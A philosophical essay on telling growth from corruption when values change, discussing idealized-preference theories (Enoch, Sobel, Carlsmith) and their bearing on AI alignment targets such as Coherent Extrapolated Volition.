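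Carroll and colleagues also describe a mirror case, in which Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which energises her, or leave her alone. Tired Diana gives 10 points to being left alone and −100 to being nudged, while energised Diana gives them −100 and 100. Bob's numbers are the same. Many people would trust Bob's natural self over the conspiracy theorist, and energised Diana over tired Diana. If both judgements are right, no formula that uses only these numbers can give the right answer for both people.

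The intuition about Diana is weaker than the one about the heir. Carroll and colleagues accept it only for the sake of argument, and point out that a trainer who keeps nudging her may be paternalistic. But even if we know the numbers perfectly, we can't work out from them alone whether to side with the person before the change or after it.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and conclude that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious. One uses as its standard the preferences the person would have had without the system. This may protect Bob, but it can't help with the Russian, whose ideals fade without any AI. Another treats a single set of preferences as correct, perhaps those of an idealized self. This could give the right answers if we picked the right set, but they say that picking it requires a normative choice.

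### Standards for changing one's mind

An anti-realist has a better reply than any of these rules. People have views about good and bad ways to change their minds, as well as about land and slavery. Suppose the young Russian thinks that argument is a good reason to change his mind and that comfort is a bad one. He fears that once he has money and servants, he will find reasons to keep them, not that someone will refute socialism. If that happens, the change is bad by his own standards for changing his mind. Suppose the heir has the same standards. He reads the memoirs of people who escaped from slavery, finds that he can't answer them, and gives up his defence of slavery although he will lose his fortune. The change is bad according to his old belief in slavery, but good by his standards for changing his mind. We can therefore reach the usual verdicts on both men using only standards that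 they hold themselves.

This reply explains a good deal, but the Russian's belief in argument doesn't support everything he asks of his wife. She must refuse if he *ever* changes his mind, even if he does so because he has learned that his plan would ruin the peasants. The reply also makes his case more like that of Parfit's smoker. If comfort distorts a rich man's thinking as addiction distorts a smoker's, his wife may refuse him without believing that the young man he was has ceased to exist.

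It can also distinguish Bob from Diana. Carroll and colleagues say that their model can't directly express preferences about how one's preferences change, and they suggest letting people evaluate the changes themselves. Tired Diana may wish she were someone who exercised, while Bob has no wish to become a conspiracy theorist. This would be a real difference between them, although it doesn't appear in the original numbers.

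Keswani and colleagues, who repeatedly asked people which of two patients should get a kidney, take a similar view of changing moral preferences. They say that whether AI should follow the earlier preferences, the later ones, both or neither depends on why the preferences changed. They recommend asking people for their reasons as well as recording their choices. However, time spent on a decision may be a poor sign of good reflection. In their data, participants who took longer were slightly less consistent, even after accounting for how hard they found the decisions.

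The reply works for the Russian and the heir because we assume that comfort changed the Russian and argument changed the heir. In the original comparison, both changed through the same process, and we can assume that again.

Suppose comfort changes them both. The heir moves to Boston, where his new friends are abolitionists and owning slaves is socially embarrassing. He stops defending slavery because it is easier to agree with them. By his own standards this is a bad way to change his mind, and we may not admire him for it. But he has still come to oppose slavery, and most of us would call that a change for the better.

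Now suppose that argument changes them both. The abolitionist's son is the clearer case. He reads the ablest defenders of slavery, allows for his financial interest in their conclusions, checks each step as carefully as he can and is convinced. By his own standards, he has changed his mind well. If we say he must have made a mistake only because no good argument could lead to slavery, we are judging him by the content of his new values. An anti-realist might instead predict that anyone with ordinary human sympathies who reasoned carefully would reject slavery. That may well be true of most people, but it is a claim about what people already value, and we can't use it to judge someone whose sympathies are narrower.

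We have assumed so far that both men trust argument, but the heir might not. He might believe that clever arguments have ruined many good families, and that a man should stand by what his father taught him. If argument then makes him an abolitionist, the change is wrong by both his earlier belief in slavery and his earlier standards for changing his mind, so an own-standards theorist would have to call it corruption. She could reply that nobody can think without trusting argument to some extent, but the heir can trust it when he buys a horse or balances his accounts and still refuse to let it change what his father taught him to believe about slavery.

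### Whether those standards can be corrupted

Standards for changing one's mind can change too. Kanwal and Tran describe several layers of preference, from passing wants to lasting commitments about who one is and which motives should govern one's actions, and argue that every layer changes over a lifetime. In his twenties the Russian distrusts comfort. By fifty he may think that this was a young man's vanity, and that a comfortable life has taught him which ideals a grown man can live by. By his old standards for changing his mind, his ideals were corrupted and so, it seems, was his judgement about how to revise them, but by his new standards both have matured. We introduced these standards to settle whether his earlier or later self should decide, and now we have to ask which self's standards to use.

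We can't always judge a change by the agent's earlier standards. A girl might grow up in a sect that teaches her to accept what the elders say and to treat her own doubts as temptation, then gradually come to trust evidence instead. Her old standards condemn this change in how she makes up her mind, but it looks like growth, and much of her later growth may depend on it. Nor can we always use the agent's later standards, because that would let Elsa's cult justify what it did to her by also teaching her that drugs and psychological pressure are good ways to learn what matters.

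We could look for still higher standards that tell a person when to revise her standards for changing her mind. Most people probably have few settled views at that level. If they do have some, we can imagine two people who share them but whose values move in opposite directions, or imagine that those standards change too. An own-standards theorist can stop at whatever level a person actually reaches and say that "corruption" has no further meaning for that person. The theorist would then have no further objection to the heir's youthful verdict on himself if he condemned becoming an abolitionist at every level he had reached.

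## The watch and the ice cream: why an improved self's preferences should count

The young heir to the plantation might condemn abolitionism at every level of his own standards and still know very little about slavery. He may never have asked any of the people his father enslaved what their lives are like. An anti-realist could therefore ask what a better-informed version of him would think of the change. She then seems not to have to choose between his earlier and later selves, since neither of them decides.

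*Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006), a blog post, gives a simple reason to count something like an improved self's preferences. Suppose an act is wrong for you if and only if you disapprove of it. Then you can never be mistaken about what is wrong for you, so you can't make moral progress and have no reason to reflect. But if wrongness depends on what you would think after learning more, you can be mistaken now and become less so over time.

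Replacing people's actual attitudes with those they would have under improved conditions is called idealization, and it has a long history. In the eighteenth century, Adam Smith asked how a well-informed and impartial spectator would respond to our conduct. John Stuart Mill proposed that if people who are fully acquainted with two options prefer one for its own sake, leaving moral considerations aside, that option does more for their well-being. Richard Brandt defined the good as what a person would desire after "cognitive psychotherapy", which *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman 1988) describes as vividly and repeatedly picturing every available fact that would affect one's desires. Peter Railton asks what a fully informed version of me, who makes no mistakes in reasoning, would want me to want in my actual situation. David Lewis (1989), not the C. S. Lewis of the earlier argument,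 holds that values are what we would be disposed to value if we could imagine them fully. Idealizing subjectivists add that my improved self's preferences make a thing valuable for me, rather than only indicating that it is.

### Enoch's watch

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, questions whether subjectivists have any reason to improve the self. Before relying on a watch, we might change its battery or have someone clean it. These precautions make sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch, so a neglected watch can be wrong. But suppose the watch's reading determined the time. If it read ten past four, it would be ten past four, even if the battery was dying, and we would have no reason to change the battery. Subjectivists think desires make things good for people in much this way, yet they want to improve the desires first.

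The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Subjectivists hold that a person's desires make things good for that person.
2. The thoughts that attract people to subjectivism favour the desires a person actually has, so a subjectivist who prefers idealized desires needs a reason.
3. The natural reason to improve a procedure is that it will then track some independent fact more reliably.
4. Subjectivists can't give this reason, because they think that no fact about what is good for a person is independent of the procedure.
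5. They have no other good reason that is compatible with subjectivism.
6. So when subjectivists idealize, they do it ad hoc.

If Enoch is right, subjectivists must either rely on people's actual desires and accept absurd verdicts about what is good for them, or idealize those desires and admit that values don't depend on desires after all. Subjectivists who idealize without admitting this are, in Rawls's terms, treating reflection as a trial while claiming that it is a fair bet.

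Enoch supports step 5 by elimination. He considers four reasons for idealizing and challenges subjectivists to find another. The first is the natural reason in step 3. The second is that theories with idealization give better verdicts. Enoch grants for the sake of argument that all their verdicts are right, but replies that we could in principle construct many theories with the same verdicts, so we need a further reason to accept an idealizing theory. His reply has some force when the verdicts are about corruption. If we design an improved self to condemn whatever we already call corrupt, we can't explain why those things are corrupt by saying the improved self condemns them.

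The third reason, which David Lewis suggested, is that we already idealize in ordinary life. If I can't decide whether a job would be good for me, I try to imagine it in detail, and I trust my desires more when I can imagine it well. Enoch thinks the best explanation of this practice is that people believe, perhaps falsely, in values that don't depend on them, and imagine the job to find out whether it is good.

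A subjectivist could instead admit that ordinary talk about value is confused and offer a replacement that preserves most of it. Enoch concedes that his argument doesn't apply to this fourth reason. His official conclusion is therefore only that a theory is unlikely to be able to justify idealizing unless it openly revises ordinary value talk. This is a large concession, because several leading idealizers, including Brandt, Railton and David Lewis, offered their theories as revisions.

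But a subjectivist who makes this revision may have to concede C. S. Lewis's point that people who call a change corrupt mean to measure it against an independent standard. She then offers them a new meaning for "corrupt" that doesn't require one. This might work somewhat as it does with colour. Someone who learns that redness depends on how things look to people can still take a tie to the window before deciding whether it is red. But little depends on our choice to judge colours by daylight instead of candlelight, whereas the choice between a man's calm self and his angry self may decide whether we call him corrupt.

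### Sobel's ice cream

Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, offers a reason that Enoch doesn't consider. He discusses only well-being, though he believes his argument extends to reasons for action. Suppose we want to find out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. We might have her cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry for each, and vary the order so that the toothpaste she used that morning doesn't always spoil the same one. We could also run the test double-blind. These precautions make sense even if there is no flavour she *ought* to like best, because they give her an accurate idea of what each one is like.

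Sobel agrees with Enoch that we improve the procedure to get an independent fact right. But for Sobel, that fact is what it would be like to eat the ice cream, or more generally to have the option as part of one's life, and this isn't a fact about value. A subjectivist can accept that this fact is independent of what the person wants and still hold that the option's value to her depends on what she wants once she knows the fact.

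She also has a reason of her own to care about that fact. Sobel imagines a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and that the marriage would be miserable. In the ordinary sense she does want to marry him, but the marriage she wants is the one she imagines, which isn't available. Sobel says that such a desire isn't for the option as it really is. We mean something similar when we get what we wanted and say that we didn't "really" want it. If a person's desires determine what is good for her, it seems natural to give more authority to her desires for things as they really are, and we don't need an independent standard of good marriages to see why.

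He adds that anyone who wanted to rig the verdicts would be foolish to choose full information as the condition, since a common complaint about these theories is that we can hardly ever tell what a fully informed person would want.

The marriage is an easier case for Sobel than his example of someone who has no desire for pineapple but would love it if she tasted it. She has no mistaken desire for us to correct. Sobel could say that she is indifferent only to pineapple as she imagines it, which seems right. But then a desire she has never had would determine what is good for her, which Enoch thinks should trouble subjectivists.

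To support step 2, Enoch points to two thoughts that lead people to subjectivism. Railton thinks that what is good for me must suit or engage me. Bernard Williams thinks that my reasons must be able to explain what I do. Enoch argues that both thoughts are about me as I actually am, not some better-informed adviser.

Sobel replies that Railton wanted to rule out a good that would be "intolerably alienating", and that a good needn't be alienating just because I don't yet want it. If I would love butter pecan ice cream on trying it, it suits me already. Parents appeal to this when they say "try it, you might like it". Visitors to a town ask the locals where to eat, and it would be very odd to refuse their advice because it might give you alien desires. People also sometimes feel alienated from desires they actually have, as a smoker may from his craving, and Enoch's version of subjectivism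 would give those desires full authority. Williams requires only that a reason *could* motivate me if I deliberated well. If reasons had to motivate people as they are, nobody could ever fail to act on one.

Sobel credits a referee with a more awkward possibility, that the ice cream test may only tell the taster how to get what she wanted all along, a flavour she would enjoy. Donald Hubin defends a subjectivism of this kind, which gives authority only to the things people already want for their own sake. Sobel answers that Enoch can't use this idea against him, because Enoch says that Hubin also owes us a reason for counting some desires and not others. *Ideals From A Distance*, a dissertation on objections to idealization, holds more broadly that idealization is neither necessary nor sufficient for a theory to be ad hoc.

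That may answer Enoch, but the worry remains for value change. If information could only improve our choice of means, Sobel's test would not help us tell growth from corruption. A better case for his purposes is a man who wants fame for its own sake, becomes famous and finds that he no longer cares about it. It is simpler to say that he learned what fame was like and stopped valuing it than to insist that he only ever wanted to be happy. As Ammann observed about chocolate and pleasure, that second kind of explanation fits whatever happens.

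Enoch continued to press his objection in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, but Sobel seems to have met the challenge of finding a reason for idealizing that a subjectivist could accept. The harder question here is how much idealizing his reason supports.

### Changes that depend on ignorance

Suppose a man is fond of the family next door. His newspaper starts printing invented stories about crimes committed by people of their religion, and after a year he hates them. If he learned that the stories were false and came to know the family better, he would stop. He hates the neighbours as he falsely imagines them, just as the woman wanted an imaginary marriage. A subjectivist can therefore call the change corruption without assuming that hatred is bad regardless of what anyone thinks. She needs only the facts about the newspaper and the neighbours, and a claim about how the man would feel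 if he knew those facts. This gives her a standard that is independent of both his earlier and his later values, as C. S. Lewis demanded, but that still depends on someone's attitudes.

The same approach explains why we would let Elsa keep her love of jazz but not a love of informing on her neighbours. She would probably still love jazz after learning the truth about the cult, but she might well stop loving informing once she saw what happened to the neighbours. The test is whether she would keep a value after learning the truth, and she might keep one even if lies had produced it.

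The Russian nobleman is a harder case. Suppose that at fifty he has spent years among the peasants and years running the estate. He knows how many of their children will survive the winter if he gives up the land and how many if he keeps it. He remembers his old ideals clearly, and he wants to keep the land. He wants the estate as it really is, so Sobel's reason for idealizing gives us no grounds to discount his desire. The same is true of the man who freely learned to despise the weak, if he has known many weak people and has been weak himself.

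A subjectivist might answer that the Russian knows about the children only as a number in a ledger. Sobel quotes Henry Sidgwick, who asked for a "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual", and the Russian may have stopped picturing the hungry households long ago. If someone made him picture them, his ideals might return. This failure to picture the harm probably explains much real corruption, since people who profit from a harm often prefer not to look at it closely.

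But Sobel's forecast covers what an option would be like as part of the person's own life, as we would expect in a theory of well-being. To judge the Russian's values morally, a subjectivist would have to extend the forecast to everyone the estate affects, which she can defend as part of understanding the estate accurately. Even then, the Russian might picture the hunger as vividly as he did at twenty but mind it less.

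In that case there are two fully informed Russians, the young idealist and the landlord, and they disagree. We then have to choose between them, which the improved self was supposed to make unnecessary. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, describes a case that isolates the problem. You are thinking of getting married, and you know that you will prefer being single if you marry and being married if you stay single. More information about marriage won't help, because you already know how your choice will change your preferences.

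### Calm, empathy and impartiality

When we imagine people at their best, we usually imagine them calm, empathetic and unbiased as well as informed. Sobel's reason supports each of these conditions to some extent. Panic can make a small danger look enormous, and calming a frightened person is then like cleansing the taster's palate. But anger can leave a person's view of the facts accurate and change only what he wants to do about them. If we still prefer his calm self, we need another reason. Calm doesn't always favour the better values either, since the comfortable landlord may well be calmer than the student he used to be.

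Empathy can mean imagining accurately what someone else feels, and a person who can't do that doesn't fully understand what her choices involve. It can also mean caring about what they feel. A bully may use the first kind to work out which remarks will hurt, and lack only the second. If we give his improved self concern for his victims, we are changing his values directly rather than just informing him.

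Bias is similar. A man who overestimates his own talents has made a factual mistake that information would correct, but one who knows exactly how talented he is and wants the job for himself anyway has made no such mistake. Sobel mentions and sets aside a second reason for idealizing, that desires based on complete and accurate facts are more rational. That reason doesn't help either, because the biased man may have all his facts right.

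So we need a separate argument for impartiality, and Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, finds one in Adam Smith. We grow up judging other people and seeing ourselves through their eyes. Eventually we notice that our judges are often badly informed or have something to gain. We also want to deserve praise, not just receive it. We therefore imagine a spectator who knows the facts and has no stake, and we judge ourselves by that spectator's response. If this is right, impartiality satisfies a wish that people already have, so it isn't an arbitrary addition. Ben-Moshe doesn't claim to have refuted the realist, who may say that an impartial spectator is better at detecting moral truths.

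Ben-Moshe distinguishes two stages in how this spectator develops. At first, the spectator applies a society's own standards fairly. In the heir's society, this might mean weighing all slaveholders' interests equally and ignoring everyone they enslave. Later, people imagine a spectator who belongs to no particular society and considers everyone an action affects. This spectator would prohibit slavery, so we could use that response to say that the heir grew when he became an abolitionist.

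The hard part is getting from the first stage to the second. Ben-Moshe answers that we mustn't limit "other people" arbitrarily, but the young heir would deny that his limit is arbitrary. If he excludes enslaved people because he has false beliefs about them, Sobel's reason for idealizing is enough to correct him. If he knows what they are like and still thinks their interests don't count, we can call his limit arbitrary only by judging that they do count. That judgement is surely right, but it doesn't follow from his wish to deserve praise, since he might wish to deserve only slaveholders' praise.

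### Too many first kisses

An older objection is that nobody could be well enough informed. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the whole approach was unworkable, and his later paper recalls one of his examples. To know which first kiss would be best for you, your improved self would need to know what each one would be like. But after the first few, she could no longer experience one as a first kiss. If she forgets each kiss before the next, she can experience each as a first kiss, but her judgements at different times may conflict, and it isn't clear how to combine them.

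Velleman also doubted that anyone could perfectly forecast every life open to a person, as did Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, and Loeb (1995). Loeb noted that it might take lifetimes to learn enough. Brandt's version limits the information to the science of the person's own day, but Loeb objected that what is good for someone would then vary implausibly with the date. As Norlin (1995) explains in a review, Rosati also argued that a person's good has to connect with what she cares about. Someone who had absorbed every life I might lead could be so unlike me that I would have little reason to care what she wanted for me. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's related remark that the limitations we idealize away help shape our capacity to value things as we do. For example, a first kiss matters to people partly because they don't know what it will be like.

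This objection bears directly on Sobel's answer to Enoch. Sobel defended idealizing because it gives people an accurate forecast of their options, and he accepts that this reason doesn't apply when an idealization can't provide one.

In *Against utilitarianism*, Gwern outlines Sobel's 1994 argument and replies that we needn't require the improved self to be infallible. One commenter there suggests that some lives may be incomparable, which needn't be a problem for the theory. Another notes that we can easily tell a day with a good book is better than a day of being beaten up by angry baboons. We could likewise judge the man with the dishonest newspaper without surveying every life he might have led. He needs to learn only that the stories were false and what his neighbours are like.

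But the first-kiss problem can arise with just two lives, and it may matter most in cases of corruption. A man who has become thoroughly cynical may no longer be able to feel what it was like to trust people, and before he became cynical, he couldn't have known what cynicism felt like. Mill wanted a judge who was fully acquainted with both options, and here there may not be one. Each self may understand the other well enough for a rough comparison, but that is least useful when the two lives differ mainly in how they feel to live.

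### Finding out what someone already values

Dorsey argues that critics and defenders of idealization have both overlooked that it can play different roles. He thinks we should use improved conditions to find out what a person already values, not to replace her values with those of a better-informed self. Someone exhausted by her work may still value it even when she feels no desire to continue, so we would learn more about her values by asking her after a holiday.

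This lets the subjectivist accept the comparison with the watch. What a person values is a fact about her, and her feelings on a bad day may be poor evidence of it, so we have a reason to improve her conditions before asking what she values. That fact still depends on her attitudes, not on an independent standard of value. She may not need to know about every life she could have led, since we are asking only what she values now.

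Dorsey's approach helps when someone's values only seem to have changed. Suppose the Russian asks for his land back during a week of panic about his debts. If he would still care more about the peasants once the panic had passed, he hasn't lost his ideals, and his wife can refuse him by appealing to his present values. But suppose she waits a year, and he still wants the land when he is rested, solvent and thinking clearly. Then she has good evidence that he really values it and has lost his ideals. She can no longer appeal to his present values, and learning what they are gives her no reason to call the change corruption.

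## The novel that turns readers into egoists: telling insight from brainwashing

Sobel gave subjectivists a reason to care what a better-informed self would want. But people become better informed by reading, talking and trying things, and some of these experiences may change them in ways that have little to do with information. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith 2021) describes a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists. The novel contains no falsehoods and no direct errors of logic. An altruist learns, to her dismay, that it would convert her too. She now thinks that reading it would brainwash her, although if she read it, she would think it had shown her a more compelling way to live.

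The man who came to hate his neighbours had read lies about them, so we could ask how he would feel without the lies, but the novel contains no lies to correct. Idealizing subjectivists have to decide whether the altruist's improved self has read the novel. If it hasn't, they can say the novel would corrupt her, but if it has, her altruism may have been a kind of ignorance.

Carlsmith's second case is a machine that induces bliss. People who spend time in it regularly come to think that doing so is the highest good. The machine works by giving the brain strong reward signals, but travel, good food and romantic love do that too, and Carlsmith supposes that the machine doesn't differ from them in kind. A woman who now cares about many things more than pleasure learns that she would come to agree with the machine's users if she used it.

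The machine's users are glad of their craving, whereas Parfit's smoker wants help in resisting his, so the label "addiction" doesn't seem to fit. They have also lived ordinary lives, so they know both options, and by Mill's test their preference counts in the machine's favour. Sobel's ice cream test doesn't help much either, because trying the machine changes what a person wants.

Loeb points out that full-information theories rest partly on the intuition that a person's fully informed motives are improvements on her uninformed ones. The novel and the machine make this intuition harder to accept. The novel may give its readers some ordinary insight. A woman who has worn herself out for ungrateful relatives might learn from it how much she has given up, and decide that her own life matters too. But she goes further and concludes that only her own life matters, and it is hard to name a fact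 she learned that would explain this last step.

### Why her present values can't settle it

Carlsmith explains why idealizing subjectivists can't simply reply that the altruist values other people, that the novel would stop her valuing them, and that a procedure that changes her values can't tell us what they are. He imagines Clippy, a robot with a slot in its design where the programmers have written that it should maximize paperclips. We could make Clippy as knowledgeable and intelligent as we liked and check that the goal was still in the slot. But we wouldn't need to idealize Clippy to find out what it values, because we could just read the slot. Human beings have no such slot, and Carlsmith thinks our beliefs, desires and habits of thought are a tangle, which idealizing subjectivists want their procedure to turn into a definite set of values. Until it does, there is no definite set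 for the procedure to preserve.

This may exaggerate how unsettled people's values are, and Carlsmith allows that the point is disputable. A woman who has nursed the sick for thirty years is settled in her view that other people matter. Dorsey might say that we can find out what she values now without asking how a novel would change her. But the heir to the plantation is just as settled in his views, so if settled commitments are exempt from correction, his are too.

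Idealizing subjectivists also can't appeal to an independent truth. If a fiery speaker persuades a crowd that two plus two is five, we know that he has misled them, however enlightened they feel. A moral realist could say something similar about the novel. If other people's suffering matters whatever anyone thinks, then readers who stop caring about it have lost sight of a fact. The realist might never convince an egoist of this, but she can say what they disagree about. Enoch gives the example of someone whose watch determines the time. Idealizing subjectivists are like that person if he owned two such watches and they showed different times.

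### Persuasion that would work for any message

Perhaps we can recognise brainwashing by how easily the same method could have instilled a different belief or value. If someone could convince you of anything with a speech or a pattern of pixels on a screen, it seems suspicious that you now believe what they chose. This test gives good answers in several earlier cases. Elsa's cult might have made her love chess as easily as jazz. The chatbots that made some people's moral judgements stricter could also make other people's more lenient. But Daniel's friend could hardly have made him love chess by taking him to jazz concerts.

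Carlsmith finds two difficulties with the test. The first is that it counts too much as brainwashing. Most people would have grown just as attached to a different home town or family if they had been raised in one, but few of us think this makes love of one's family a kind of mind control.

The test also misses some worrying messages, because they may work only through their content. If someone rewrote the novel with a generous hero and it left readers unmoved, the original would pass the test, although the altruist would have as much reason to fear it as before. The machine is harder to classify. It seems to fail if the same reward signals could make people devoted to staring at a wall, but travel and romantic love also work through reward, so they may fail too.

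Subjectivists also need a reason to accept the test. We usually distrust someone who could convince us of anything because his success isn't evidence that he is right. As Carlsmith notes, subjectivists can't give this reason, since it assumes an independent truth. They could say that people don't want to be influenced this way. That is probably true of most people, but the test then depends on what a person wants and doesn't protect anyone who doesn't mind such influence.

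### Choosing a procedure without consulting her

Without a simple test for brainwashing, subjectivists have to say which procedure produces the improved self. Carlsmith considers choosing the procedure without reference to the person's attitudes, by her actual attitudes, or by her idealized attitudes.

Full information is the best candidate that doesn't depend on her attitudes. Part of its appeal comes from cases like Alfred's. Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but it is an unconscious robot. Once he learns this, he will stop caring about it in the same way, and nobody would say the information had brainwashed him. Carlsmith suspects that people accept idealizing subjectivism partly because they have cases like this in mind. But subjectivists also want the view to resolve cases like Giovanni's. Giovanni thinks that he mustn't let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that he may buy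 a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and that there is no morally relevant difference between the two cases. He has to give up one of these views, but he may already know all the relevant facts about suits and children.

A more ambitious argument is that if there are no independent truths about value, a fully informed person has nothing left to learn, and what she values is up to her. Carlsmith has some sympathy for this argument but doubts that it establishes much. Many anti-realists agree with Hume that facts about the world can't determine what we should want for its own sake. If the facts we know now can't settle a conflict between two such wants, it is hard to see why knowing all the facts would.

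A fully informed self may also be too strange to trust. Carlsmith suggests that a version of himself might need a brain the size of a galaxy to hold so much information. This "galaxy Joe" might want to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors, and be unable to explain why to anyone with an ordinary brain. He might also insist that creating happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith would agree with galaxy Joe if he became him. But we could also imagine a dog's mind enlarged to the size of a galaxy, and it would be odd for the dog's owner to ask what that mind would want before deciding whether to put the dog down.

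Even with full information, the altruist's improved self may not have read the novel in the way that matters. She would know every sentence, and exactly how it affects people, but she might not become absorbed in it as its readers do. A critic might read it like that. We would then have to decide whether the critic was missing something or protecting herself, which is much the same question as whether the novel gives its readers insight.

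We could add to the procedure a requirement that the improved self be empathetic, and she may well then resist the novel. But an egoist would object that this builds in altruism, and would ask why we didn't require her to be bold instead. Reflective equilibrium looks more neutral. A person reaches it by adjusting her general principles and her judgements about particular cases until they fit together. But she needs some way to decide how much a simple principle should count against a strong judgement about a case. Carlsmith considers the suggestion that we copy whatever balance works in science, where we can check the results. He asks why a balance that is good for finding independent truths should also be right where no such truths exist.

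### Using the attitudes she has

Letting the altruist choose the procedure seems more in the spirit of subjectivism. If she distrusts books that make selfishness attractive, her improved self hasn't read this one, so the novel would corrupt her. The answer might be different for someone who prizes intellectual daring. We gave a similar reply in the case of the Russian nobleman, who had standards for changing his mind as well as views about land.

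But her views about how to change her mind may conflict as much as her other values do. She may want to stay kind, and also think it cowardly to avoid a book because it might persuade her. We can't resolve this conflict by running the procedure she favours, because she hasn't settled on one. Carlsmith compares the attempt to telling people who disagree about voting procedures to settle the matter by voting in the best way.

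Even if she favours one procedure, we need a reason to let that preference overrule everything else she cares about. Carlsmith's example is Harriet, who has a sadistic desire for a co-worker to fail and suffer, and wishes she didn't. Most of us side with the wish, but Carlsmith asks why one desire should have more authority than another just because it is about that other desire. The question is more pressing if Harriet instead feels sorry for her co-worker and wishes she didn't, because she admires ruthless people, since far fewer of us would side with that wish.

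This approach also makes her views about procedure infallible. We use those views to decide which of her other attitudes are mistakes, so we have no way to decide whether the views themselves are mistaken. People don't normally reflect this way. If my favourite method of reflection told me to give up something I cherish, I might doubt the method. Some people also favour terrible methods. Carlsmith imagines people who would fix their beliefs early and remain ignorant forever, and others who would happily look at whirling pixels that reprogram them. We want to tell them they would choose a different procedure if they knew better.

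### Using the attitudes she would have

Saying this appeals to a person's idealized attitudes, and Carlsmith points out that a simple version of the appeal is circular. On that version, the right procedure for idealizing the altruist is the one she would choose if she were idealized, but we don't know what she would choose until we know which procedure idealizes her.

We could require only that a person who has gone through a procedure would choose it again. Readers of the novel are glad they read it, so reading it meets this condition. But an altruist who never opens the novel may be just as glad she didn't, so avoiding it meets the condition too. Carlsmith adds that anyone who could brainwash you into wanting nothing but paperclips could probably make you regard the process as "seeing the light". Elsa met Kanwal and Tran's condition of reflective endorsement for the same reason.

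We might try to make the procedure safer by adding checks. Suppose ten copies of you think for a thousand years, and never take a step that another ten copies would reject after thinking about it for a thousand years. Carlsmith asks why there shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a billion years, or further copies to check the checkers. If we only wanted a better adviser than our present selves, we could stop at some reasonable point. But idealizing subjectivists want a procedure whose result is right by definition, and wherever they stop, it seems one more check might have found a mistake.

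In the comments on *On the limits of idealized values*, a reader suggests taking small steps, so that each improved self approves the next improvement. For example, people who weren't busy fending off catastrophe might be better placed than we are to decide how to improve themselves further. Carlsmith agrees that we could reasonably defer to such selves. But the reader admits that the method loses much of its value once we have fixed the most obvious problems, and that even the early steps involve value judgements. Small steps can also lead a long way in a bad direction, as the murder pills did.

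### Two readers and two books

Carlsmith also worries that the result may depend on the order in which people learn things, even if everyone learns everything eventually. Suppose that Ruth and Maud begin with exactly the same values. Let $c$ measure how much a reader cares about strangers, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as she cares about herself), and suppose they both start at 0.5. Both will read the egoist novel and a memoir by a doctor who worked through a famine. The effect of each book depends on how much the reader cares about strangers when she opens it:

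$$\text{Novel}(c)=\begin{cases}0.1 & \text{if } c<0.7\\ c & \text{if } c\ge 0.7\end{cases}\qquad \text{Memoir}(c)=\begin{cases}0.8 & \text{if } c>0.3\\ c & \text{if } c\le 0.3\end{cases}$$

The novel turns readers who care moderately about strangers into egoists, but readers who care a great deal about strangers find its hero repellent. The memoir moves most readers, but a confirmed egoist thinks the doctor wasted his life.

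| | At the start | After one book | After both books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth (memoir, then novel) | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Maud (novel, then memoir) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Ruth and Maud have now read the same books, and rereading them in any order would change nothing. We could tell them that the order made the difference, but this needn't make them agree. Ruth may say that the memoir prepared her to see through the novel, and Maud may say that the novel cured her of sentimentality before the memoir could exploit it. Each is glad she read the books in the order she did. We could average their values and get 0.45, but both would reject the result, and we would have to justify averaging.

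Ordinary life often seems to work like this. In Carlsmith's example, you meet Suzy, who loves the Stoics and is about to begin a medical residency. You move to Delaware with her, read Seneca and start spending time with libertarians. If you had met someone else that year, you might now care about quite different things.

If the books were evidence about some fact, their order shouldn't matter, because probability theory implies that someone who takes full account of the same evidence should reach the same conclusion whichever piece comes first. A realist could therefore say that Ruth, Maud or both have weighed the books badly. An idealizing subjectivist has no such fact to appeal to. She could count only the values that a person would reach in every order, but then neither 0.1 nor 0.8 counts, and there is no definite answer to how much strangers matter for either woman.

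### A procedure chosen in advance

Philosophers can leave the procedure vague, but anyone who wants to use such a procedure has to specify it. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes one for deciding what an extremely powerful AI should do. Yudkowsky wants the AI to act on what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together, rather than on its programmers' moral principles or whatever people say they want.

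Yudkowsky uses "extrapolating someone's volition" to mean working out what they would want under these conditions. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says Fred's volition is for box B. In a harder case, Fred decides to murder Steve. He says Steve is a danger to others, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to outgrow his own. If he did, he would be horrified that he had wanted Steve dead, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the murder as part of Fred's volition.

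The volition is "coherent" where people's extrapolated wishes agree. Arbital's later statement of the proposal, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, gives the example that nearly everyone, once extrapolated, might want the AI not to turn them into paperclips, even if they disagreed about other things.

Yudkowsky uses all three of Carlsmith's ways to choose a procedure, at different stages. The programmers pick the initial procedure, including the requirements that people know more and think faster, without first asking everyone whether they want to be extrapolated this way. Other parts depend on people's actual attitudes. Fred's hope of outgrowing his hatred, for example, counts because it is his. Finally, the extrapolated people can rewrite or replace the procedure. Yudkowsky writes that "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum," and he avoids circularity by not asking idealized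 people to choose the procedure that first idealizes them.

But the result may then depend on where the programmers start. If they start with the person the altruist wishes she were, they may extrapolate someone so kind that, like Ruth, she finds the novel repellent. If they first let her learn more, she may read the novel and then wish she were more ruthless. Yudkowsky accepts that different reasonable starting points might lead to different final procedures, each best by its own criterion. He doesn't mind this, so long as we end up in "a Nice Place to Live". But Ruth and Maud might disagree about which places are nice, and the procedure can't settle their disagreement if its versions give different answers.

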